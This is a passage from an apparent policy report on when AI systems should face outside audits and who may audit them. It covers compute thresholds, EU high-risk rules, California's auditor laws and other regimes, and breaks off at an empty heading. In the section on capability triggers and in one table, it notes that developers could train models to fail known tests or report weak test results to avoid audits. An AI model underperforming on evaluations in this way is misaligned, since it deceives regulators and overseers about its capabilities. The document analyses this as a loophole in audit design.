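Compute is a useful trigger only if the most dangerous models are trained with the most compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes later training, so these models stay below 10^26 operations even under Illinois's wide definition of training.

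Earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, although GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had found that it could get more from extra post-training on a smaller model, and competition left it little time to do the same with a larger one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and fitted a simple relation:

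capability = *k* × log(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

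If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, a 36-fold reduction. A developer could then match today's 10^26 model while staying below even the European threshold. The Illinois emergency management agency must publish its first report on the Act, with any recommended changes, by 1 January 2029, about two and a half years after the governor signed the Act. Over that period, the same rate would reduce the operations needed almost 90-fold.

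The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the three LLaMA families yield different values of *k*. They also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be false. But their central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the best training methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. This makes the problem look worse, because developers with the best methods are the most likely to build a powerful model below a fixed threshold.

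How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to cover the most capable models at any given time, a fixed threshold may work for a while, because leading developers can use efficiency gains to train still stronger models and stay above it. If they want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold becomes less adequate each year, because that capability gets cheaper to produce but no less dangerous. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk suggests the second aim. Kaplan's disclosure points to a problem with either aim, because some of the models that fell below the threshold were at the frontier.

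Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said that 10^26 FLOPs had been a starting point when Anthropic supported California's law, and that since June the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures. At a sixfold improvement a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

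David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. He said on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that some leading models were less than ten times above the threshold.

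His worry about cost is harder to dismiss. A revenue condition would exempt most start-ups at first, but successful ones could outgrow the exemption. Sacks had already complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Whether that would be excessive depends on how much an audit costs a mid-sized company and how dangerous a 10^25 model will be by then. The efficiency estimates suggest that such a model could be as capable as a 10^26 model is now.

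### Audits of the whole company

One way to cover efficient models is to attach the duty to the developer. Once a company qualifies, an auditor would examine all its powerful models, however much compute each took to train. Illinois partly does this, since a single model above the compute threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. A commenter in backslashN's thread points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26. If they did, Anthropic will probably need an annual audit despite Kaplan's disclosure.

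But the audit would not necessarily reach the other models. The framework that Illinois requires "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the auditor checks compliance with that requirement. A company might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then, with better methods, a stronger one with 8 × 10^25. The Act requires a framework only for the first. The company may choose to include the second, but if it doesn't, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance without having examined the company's most dangerous model.

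A developer could get the same result by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities, but the operations used to train the large model do not clearly count towards the small model's total. The audit would cover the large model, which might never be released, and could leave out the small one that the public uses.

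A legislature could close this gap with a short amendment applying the framework to all of a qualifying company's general-purpose models, or at least to those that approach the capability of its frontier models. The auditor could then spend her time where the risk is. Brundage and colleagues recommend, for other reasons, auditing the organisation as a whole.

The amendment would not affect companies that never qualify. If the computation needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a newcomer could match a current 10^26 model in late 2028 with 3 × 10^24 operations. With $50 million in revenue, it would fall far short of both Illinois conditions. The revenue condition is also based on the previous year's revenue and excludes investment, so a laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing would be exempt even if its model had taken 10^27 operations. Counting affiliates' revenue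 at least prevents a large company from avoiding the duty by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

These exemptions have a purpose. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might not launch their products, and that a sudden rise in demand could encourage auditors to churn out poor work. Applying the duty more widely could therefore raise the rate of false passes. Applying it narrowly is easier to defend while competent auditors are scarce than it will be once there are more.

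### Measuring capability instead

Since compute and revenue are both proxies, a law could refer directly to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, but not the surrounding systems. Both definitions set a bar that rises as models improve, so efficiency gains do not make them obsolete.

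The scores from Ho and colleagues show how a one-year rule might have worked in late 2025. GPT-5, the strongest model in their list, scored 2.65, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 a year, so the rule would have covered models scoring at least 2.10. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, would have qualified with 2.16, while the much larger GPT-4.5 would have just missed with 2.09. But the rate of progress could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.45 to 0.67. The lower rate would have excluded o1-mini, and the higher rate would have included GPT-4.5. A company can hardly plan for an audit if the duty depends on such small differences in an outside statistical estimate.

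Deciding who measures the model's capabilities is also difficult. If developers test their own models, the trigger depends on the same private information that made outside audits necessary. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could use a weak prompt or give the model little time to work, and Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend heavily on such details. It could also train the model to do badly on known tests. If an outsider does the testing, every developer near the threshold needs an outside evaluation to find out whether it needs an outside audit. The result also comes after training, when the company may already be using the model in-house.

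Kaplan discusses pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins and is harder to fake by choosing a convenient prompt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers set common limits on this loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees both value and drawbacks in the idea. An audit requirement based on pre-training loss would miss whatever a model learned later in training, and the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that this can be a great deal.

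Brundage and colleagues discuss most of the options in the table. The second column lists some ways a developer could exploit each one.

| Trigger | How a developer could stay below it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop just short of the line, or distil a larger model | Efficient models, and models that improve when they work longer on each answer |
| Revenue | Postpone sales until after the model is finished | Rich laboratories with few customers |
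| Spending on training | Record some of the cost as general research | Cheap imitations of earlier frontier models |
| Distance behind the best model | Report scores from a weak test set-up | Specialised models with poor general scores, and strong models when progress is slow |
| Tests for a particular danger | Train the model to fail known tests | Dangers that no one has thought to test for |

Combining triggers can make an audit requirement harder or easier to avoid, depending on whether a developer must meet only one of them or all of them. Illinois requires an audit only if the model is above the compute line and the developer is above the revenue line, so a developer can avoid the audit by staying below either. Brundage and colleagues suggest that meeting any one of several thresholds could be enough, with one for general capability and others for specific risks. A biology model with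 poor conversational ability would then need an audit if it scored high enough on a test of weapons knowledge. This arrangement is harder to evade but covers more harmless models, so Brundage and colleagues also consider letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

That seems a better design than a single number, provided the regulator can also add models that the thresholds miss. Compute would still be a useful early signal because a developer knows it before the model exists. Brundage and colleagues insist that any threshold in law must be open to change, and the efficiency estimates suggest that revising it every year would not be too often. Illinois can change its 10^26 figure only by passing a new law.

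None of these triggers would cover Larch, even though its hiring tool may reject thousands of qualified women. The tool needs little compute, earns far less than $500 million and could not help anyone build a weapon.

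## Should the duty depend on what the system is used for and whom it affects?

Larch's tool escapes the triggers based on compute, revenue and capability because the harm it can do comes from how employers use it. The same program would be harmless if a book club used it to rank its members' reviews. Legislators can cover such tools by making the duty depend on use, so that any system that screens job applicants must be audited, however small the model. They can also consider how many people the system affects, how badly a mistake could hurt them, and whether they can refuse to have it used on them.

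### How a system becomes high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. *Article 6*, the European Commission's online text of the classification rule, sets out two ways a system can enter that class.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second depends on the system's use, with Annex III of the Act listing high-risk uses in eight areas. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

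The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification on a system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider". The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, so Larch would be the provider if it sold its tool in Europe.

A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6 allows this in four cases:

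- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by date.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as an interviewer's notes.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, for example by predicting how well they will work. Larch's tool profiles every applicant, so it would be high-risk.

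### Which systems need an outside assessor

People often assume that every high-risk AI system in Europe needs an outside audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists systems for hiring, promotion, grading and admissions among those that notified bodies must evaluate "through external audits" before use. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess whether products meet EU rules.

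The Act does not require third-party audits of high-risk systems used in hiring and education. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of the eight high-risk areas, including these two, follow a procedure "based on internal control", with no notified body. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration that the system conforms. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party attestation. Larch's tool would be high-risk, but only Larch would be required to check it.

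The exception is biometrics, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Even there, a provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. It needs a notified body if the standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them. When the system is for the police, or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

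Some product laws let a manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards assess its own product, even if the product contains high-risk AI. This is especially easy to miss with products, because the need for an outside assessment is part of what makes their AI high-risk. The amendments of July 2026 keep the self-assessment option, provided that the manufacturer has also applied standards covering the AI Act's own requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the amendments, warns against assuming that the Act automatically sends such products to a notified body.

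| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body, or a public regulator for police, immigration and asylum systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas, including hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
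| AI in products under EU safety law | Whoever the product law requires, which may be the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are new. The rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the amendments postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amendments also removed machinery from the last row. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

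According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If Larch started selling its tool in Europe in November 2027 and did not change the design, it could keep selling the tool indefinitely without even a self-assessment.

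The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new statute. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies for the work. Those are the right considerations, but self-assessments produce little evidence on the first, since a provider that wrongly believes its system complies will report that it does. The Commission could test this by having notified bodies repeat a random sample of self-assessments and count how many systems passed wrongly.

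### Consequential decisions in America

American bills tend to base the duty on the kind of decision a system makes. California's AB 1018, for example, covers automated systems that make "consequential decisions" about people in fields such as employment, housing, health care and financial services (StateScoop, 2025). CalMatters (2025) also lists school admissions and workplace promotions and discipline. The bill would require companies and public agencies to tell people when they use such a system, and its 2025 text also provided for third-party audits.

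This approach handles general-purpose software better than a test of intended purpose. Suppose an employer pastes 300 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best 20. The chatbot's maker never intended it for hiring, but the employer has used it to make a consequential decision. The EU's AI Act treats a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the system's new provider. But if the original maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the Act does not require it to hand over its documentation, so the employer would have to assess a system it knows little about.

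AB 1018, sponsored by the trade union Service Employees International Union California and the campaign group TechEquity Action, has moved slowly. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Bauer-Kahan then held it over to 2026 for more talks with the governor's office and more than 70 opponents. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, senators revived the bill on 21 August 2026, amended it a week later and placed it in line for a floor vote on 30 August.

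A narrower bill, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, did pass the legislature in the last hours of that session. It would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). If an automated system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision.

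Human review is cheaper than an audit and helps when the software has made an obvious mistake about one worker. It does much less about unequal treatment, which is visible only across many decisions and so can't be seen by a manager reviewing one person's file. Suppose a tool puts forward 30% of men and 22% of women, which fails Larch's four-fifths requirement. An auditor using a conventional 5% significance test would need the records of about 470 men and 470 women to have an 80% chance of telling that gap from luck.

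A law can regulate AI used for consequential decisions without requiring an outside audit. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, required an impact assessment from companies that used such systems, but they could do it themselves or hire a contractor. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

The approach also misses systems that make no decisions. A companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend, can cause harm through conversation, for example by encouraging a lonely 13-year-old to stop eating. California legislators have therefore proposed separate audit duties for companion chatbots in AB 2023 and SB 1119. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the state had not yet enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

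Writing a separate bill for each kind of product lets legislators name the harm they have in mind, which helps auditors decide what to test. But legislators tend to notice a product only after it has hurt someone, and companies can redescribe their products to avoid a bill's requirements. A developer might relabel its companion chatbot a "study helper" without changing its conversations.

### Weighing the people affected

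A list of covered uses is a shortcut for describing the systems most likely to do harm. Legislators include hiring because a bad hiring tool can hurt many people who have little choice about whether it is used on them. A law could refer directly to the harm a system can do, the number of people it affects, and how much choice they have.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to Annex III. They include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether people can realistically opt out, whether their age, knowledge or circumstances put them in a weak position, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. Under the article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must weigh these concerns against the system's benefits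 and any protection that existing law already gives.

The Commission applies these criteria to classes of use, not to individual systems, and it can add a use only within the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot for children would raise concern under the vulnerability criterion, but it belongs to none of those areas, so covering it would require amending the Act.

An audit trigger that applied the criteria to each system would need a rule for combining them. Suppose one system handles 100,000 parking permit applications a year and gets 1% wrong, so 1,000 people wait an extra week. Another recommends decisions on 400 asylum claims and gets 5% wrong, so 20 people may be sent back to a country where they are in danger. A threshold of 5,000 people affected would require an audit of the first system but not the second. Multiplying the number of people by the severity of the harm would help,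 but somebody would then have to decide how many delayed parking permits equal one wrongful deportation.

It seems better to require an audit for severe and irreversible harm however few people are affected, and to set a threshold number of people for milder harms. The number of people also limits what an audit can show. An employer with 60 applicants a year will never have the 940 records that the comparison above required, so an auditor could conclude very little from its selection rates. Larch can pool the records of all its customers, so legislators who want a usable answer about a small employer's software should put the duty on the developer. The pooled result may still hide an employer with an unusual cut-off.

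Whether the law should step in at all depends partly on whether people can refuse the system. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can ignore it, but a claimant whose only income is a state benefit cannot switch to another welfare office.

### A benefits claim under Canada's rules

Canada's federal government uses criteria of this sort to score automated systems. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The directive does not apply to private companies.

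Answers that indicate more risk add more points to the risk score. The questions cover the project, the technology, the decision, the data and the likely impact, including how long the effects would last and how easily officials could reverse them. In a second set of questions, departments earn mitigation points for precautions such as consulting the people affected, testing the data for bias and offering an appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of the highest possible risk score: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that.

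Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to approve claims for a disability benefit. The claimants are vulnerable, a refusal could leave them without rent money for months, and the data include medical records. But claimants can appeal, and officials can make back payments. If these answers earn 58% of the risk points, the system is at Level III on that score alone. If the department also earns 82% of the mitigation points, the system's score falls to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3%, which is Level II.

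Under the rules as revised in 2023, Levels II and III both require the department to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live. The expert may come from a university, a non-profit, a contractor or another government body. Level IV requires two experts, and Level I requires none. The drop from Level III to Level II therefore leaves the outside review unchanged, but it allows the software to make the final decision on claims, which a person must make at Level III.

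If the department had earned 79% of the mitigation points instead of 82%, it would have received no deduction and would have had to keep a human decision-maker. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and one more favourable answer about its own precautions could make that difference.

The review is also weaker than an audit because the expert need not sign a conclusion and may be a civil servant. Adding up the points is also a problem, since a simple program with clean data can score low even if its mistakes are irreversible. Still, departments have to publish their results, so claimants and journalists have a specific score to dispute.

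### When the company classifies itself

Most of these triggers require someone to make a judgement first. Training compute and revenue can be checked in a company's records, but whether a program does merely "preparatory" work is arguable. In the EU, the provider makes that judgement. It must record its reasoning before putting the system on the market, show the record to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

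The database entry has become less informative. Until the 2026 amendments, the provider would have had to include a short summary of its grounds for claiming an exemption, but the version in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* no longer contains that item. The provider still has to describe the system's intended purpose and name the exemption it relies on. A job applicant who looked up a rival to Larch's tool might learn that it "supports recruitment" and performs "a preparatory task", but not why the company thinks so. The stated reason for the change in the amending regulation is simplification. The change probably saves each provider only an hour or two, because the provider still has to write the full assessment.

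National authorities can overrule a provider's claim that its system is exempt. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system and, if it is high-risk, order the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

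A provider with a plausible case for exemption therefore has little to lose by claiming it. If compliance would cost €200,000 and authorities examine one exempted system in ten, a provider that claims the exemption has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying the same €200,000 later. Its expected cost is €20,000. Fines for deliberate evasion raise that cost only if the authority can prove that the provider meant to evade the rules, which will be hard when the company has a well-written assessment on file.

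Honest providers also have trouble classifying their systems, and a small company without a lawyer could easily make a mistake. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only drafts, on 19 May, and consulted on them until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

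A legislature could let companies classify their own systems instead of having a regulator classify every one, require them to publish their reasons, and have an outsider check the exemptions they claim. The check could be limited to reading the sales material, watching a few customers use the system, and reporting whether the use matched the exemption. It might expose a problem with the exemption claimed by Larch's rival, whose "preparatory" tool came with a button for rejecting everyone below a chosen score.

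### Five systems and four triggers

The table applies the main triggers to five invented systems. "Impact" here means that the system could seriously harm people who are vulnerable or cannot avoid it.

| System | Compute and revenue, as in Illinois | Listed use, as in the EU | Consequential decision | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a company with $5 billion in revenue | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | No, unless the developer offers it for a listed use | Only when someone uses it for one | Yes, for instance through cyberattacks |
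| Larch's hiring tool | No | Yes, but Larch assesses itself | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital's emergency triage tool | No | Yes, with an outside assessor if medical-device law requires one | Yes | Yes, and often irreversible |
| A small company's companion chatbot for children | No | No | No | Yes, because of the users' age |
| A coding agent that a bank uses on its own systems | No | No | No | Unclear until something breaks |

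No single column is enough. The impact column comes closest but leaves the most to judgement. A legislature could make any one of the triggers sufficient, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for thresholds on frontier models, and let the trigger determine what the auditor examines. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that proposals for third-party assessment already cover systems ranging from simple ones with one well-defined use to complex ones with many. Larch's auditor should examine selection rates and need not assess biological weapons risk. If Larch built its next tool on the frontier model in the first row, its auditor could rely on the developer's audit for security and concentrate on hiring.

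Triggers that are easy to meet will catch many harmless systems, so the depth of the audit has to vary. Whether the harm can be reversed is a good guide to when the audit should happen. A triage tool that sends a heart-attack patient to the back of the queue can cause irreversible harm, which is a reason to examine it fully before the hospital starts using it. Employers can reconsider wrongly rejected applicants, at least in principle, and evidence on selection rates comes only from use. Larch's examination could therefore follow six months after launch, with a lighter review in later years unless the tool changes. For the parking-permit system, an annual check of a few hundred records using agreed-upon procedures would probably be enough.

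Audit criteria can also take account of a system's use and the people it affects. SB 813, California's bill on auditing standards, would have a state commission write advanced standards under which auditors judge whether a system's risk is appropriate given its purpose, the populations affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Under such a standard, an auditor could accept a given error rate in a tool for booking meeting rooms but not in one for booking chemotherapy. However, it is much harder to judge consistently whether a risk is "appropriate" than whether a system meets a four-fifths ratio.

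The bank's coding agent could need an audit only under the last column, depending on what the bank allows it to do. An agent that only suggests code to an engineer is much like a spelling checker, but one that can change the payments system overnight could stop thousands of people's wages. A trigger based on permissions would distinguish the two, and the bank could check its own access settings to see whether it applies. A legislature could instead require an audit only after an incident, which would spare most companies the expense but would not help the first people to lose their wages.

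## Who should be allowed to audit AI?

A trigger determines which systems need an audit, but not who may carry it out. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The quoted wording would allow a company to hire METR, a large accounting firm or a consultant who had never examined a model.

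### Four ways to control entry

Suppose a statistician wants to set up a firm and audit Larch's hiring tool. The weakest control is registration, which requires her only to file a complete form. If the agency later strikes her off, she loses the right to practise where registration is compulsory, but only disappears from a list where it is voluntary. Even a bare register has some use, because the state learns who the auditors are and anyone with a complaint can find the person responsible.

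With voluntary certification, a professional body tests an auditor's knowledge, usually through training and an examination. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the AI assurance industry, uses "certification" in this sense, to mean recognition of an individual's competence. The body can withdraw the certificate if the auditor cheats or lets her knowledge lapse, but she is still allowed to audit without it. The certificate also provides little information about her firm, which might give her two days for a job that needs two weeks.

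Accreditation applies to the firm. Assessors from a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service typically read the firm's procedures, check how it trains staff and handles conflicts of interest, and watch some of its work. They can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. As with certification, the firm may keep auditing without it unless a law or a customer requires it.

Licensing is the strictest control because people must pass a test of competence to get a licence and cannot audit without one. An auditor who loses her licence has to stop auditing.

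| Control | What someone checks | Who checks it | What an auditor loses if struck off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | That she has filed the required information | A public agency | Her place on the list, and the right to practise if registration is compulsory |
| Voluntary certification | Her knowledge, and sometimes her experience | Usually a professional body | The title |
| Accreditation | Her firm's competence, procedures and impartiality | A recognised accreditation body | Recognition, and any work that a law or customer reserves for accredited firms |
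| Licensing | Whatever test of competence the state sets | The state or a licensing board | The right to practise |

This order ranks the controls by their legal force, not by how demanding they are. A licence with an easy examination might keep out fewer bad auditors than a voluntary certificate that is hard to earn. A legislature can give a voluntary scheme legal force by reserving certain work for its members, much as the EU does with notified bodies.

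### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

Under AB 1405, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have started enrolment two years sooner.

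The prohibition applies only to covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who checked whether a frontier developer had followed the safety framework that California requires would probably need to register, but a laboratory that only measured whether the developer's model could help someone make a pathogen probably would not. Larch's claim about selection rates also seems to fall outside the definition, because Larch chose the four-fifths requirement for itself. If so, an unregistered auditor could sign a report on the claim in 2030 without breaking this law.

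To register, an auditor files:

- her business name and contact details
- the Californian laws under which she conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of her services in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards she applies and give the basis for any claim that her methods are accurate, reliable or valid

An auditor may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure. She must pay an annual fee, which the agency may not set higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The fee could still be high if few auditors join. If the scheme cost $500,000 a year to run, 500 auditors would pay $1,000 each, but 20 would pay $25,000 each.

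An applicant doesn't sit an examination, and the law states no ground for the agency to refuse a complete application. The law requires a registered firm to assign people who together have the knowledge and skills for the job, but the firm itself judges whether they do. The agency publishes the filed information with a statement that registration is not a state endorsement. Auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising, where many readers will see the number without the statement.

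An auditor can lose her registration for breaking any of the law's rules, including those on independence and the contents of the report. The agency may investigate complaints, and must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest her removal. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. But these powers are aimed at registered auditors, and the law sets no penalty of its own for auditing without registering. California's general law against unlawful business practices might apply in that case.

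Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the form of reports if they follow their own profession's rules, including the AICPA's attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. This is reasonable because accountants already have to pass an examination, answer to a disciplinary board and risk losing their livelihood. But the examination tests accounting rather than AI, so AI audits will have to rely on the profession's code, which forbids accountants to take on work they are not competent to do, for much of the screening that an entry test would otherwise provide.

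The second law, SB 813, lets auditors gain official recognition of their expertise by being designated as independent verification organizations. The same agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. An applicant submits its proposed benchmarks and methods and evidence of its qualifications, with enough documentation for the agency to verify its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the party it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misleading statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

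The law states that no developer or user of AI has to engage an IVO. It does not give IVOs any exclusive work either, so a designation is mainly something to show customers. (A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.)

In July, the bill still included a state commission to write standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no standards for AI systems. Instead, working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety must help the agency decide what makes a good auditor.

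Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 amounts to licensing, which would require auditors to show competence before they could practice. AB 1405 restricts who may audit without checking their competence. SB 813 does check competence, but organizations that haven't been designated can still carry out audits. An independent verification organization (IVO) designated under SB 813 is closer to an accredited firm, with the state as the accreditor.

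Under AB 1405, registered auditors must obey any further professional standards that the agency adopts, including standards of competence, and the agency has a general power to make regulations. It could perhaps require auditors to show the same expertise as an IVO before they take on certain work. That would turn the register into something like a licence, and an excluded auditor could fairly argue that the legislature had chosen not to go that far.

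### Which comes first, the standards or the profession?

The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405 when it was still a bill. In a letter the committee quotes, they called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals, bound by common standards and subject to legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. On this view, a register without standards could create distrust. Two registered auditors might examine Larch's tool by different methods and reach opposite conclusions, and an employer would have no way to tell which to believe.

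The committee took the letter as an argument for building the missing framework. It concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits in California was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable. A practical reply to the trade associations is that standards for auditors need a recognised profession to write and enforce them. Accountants' standards come from bodies with members, journals and disciplinary committees. A register at least identifies the people who might form such a body, and the operating procedures that auditors file under AB 1405 will show how much their methods differ.

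Both positions have some force, but the industry's lobbying weakens its case. TechNet, one of the associations that said the register lacked standards, also opposed SB 813, which would have created them. It argued that Californian standards would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. Virginia's more cautious HB 797 provides for a study. A firm that works nationally has good reason to dislike four sets of rules. But if states accept both objections, none will ever set up a register, because they would have to wait for standards, which would in turn have to wait for national agreement.

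Groves and her co-authors interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees broadly agreed on the purpose of assurance and that it requires technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor should have and about who should certify auditors. Many wanted certification or accreditation, but some doubted that it would make auditors' work much more consistent or effective. Some also felt that technical standards can guide an audit but also narrow its scope.

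Fifteen interviews are too few to establish what the whole industry thinks, and people who sell assurance or training have an interest in how the profession develops. But the disagreement means that a legislature that wanted to write a licensing examination in 2025 could not have copied one from the profession. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would suit both Larch's statistician and someone who tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

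The British government has chosen to develop the auditing profession before regulating it. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 proposes a consortium that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards a professional certification or registration scheme. This approach avoids writing a bad test for auditors into law. But for some years auditors in Britain will not need permission to practise, and careless ones will have little reason to join a voluntary scheme.

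### Regulatory markets

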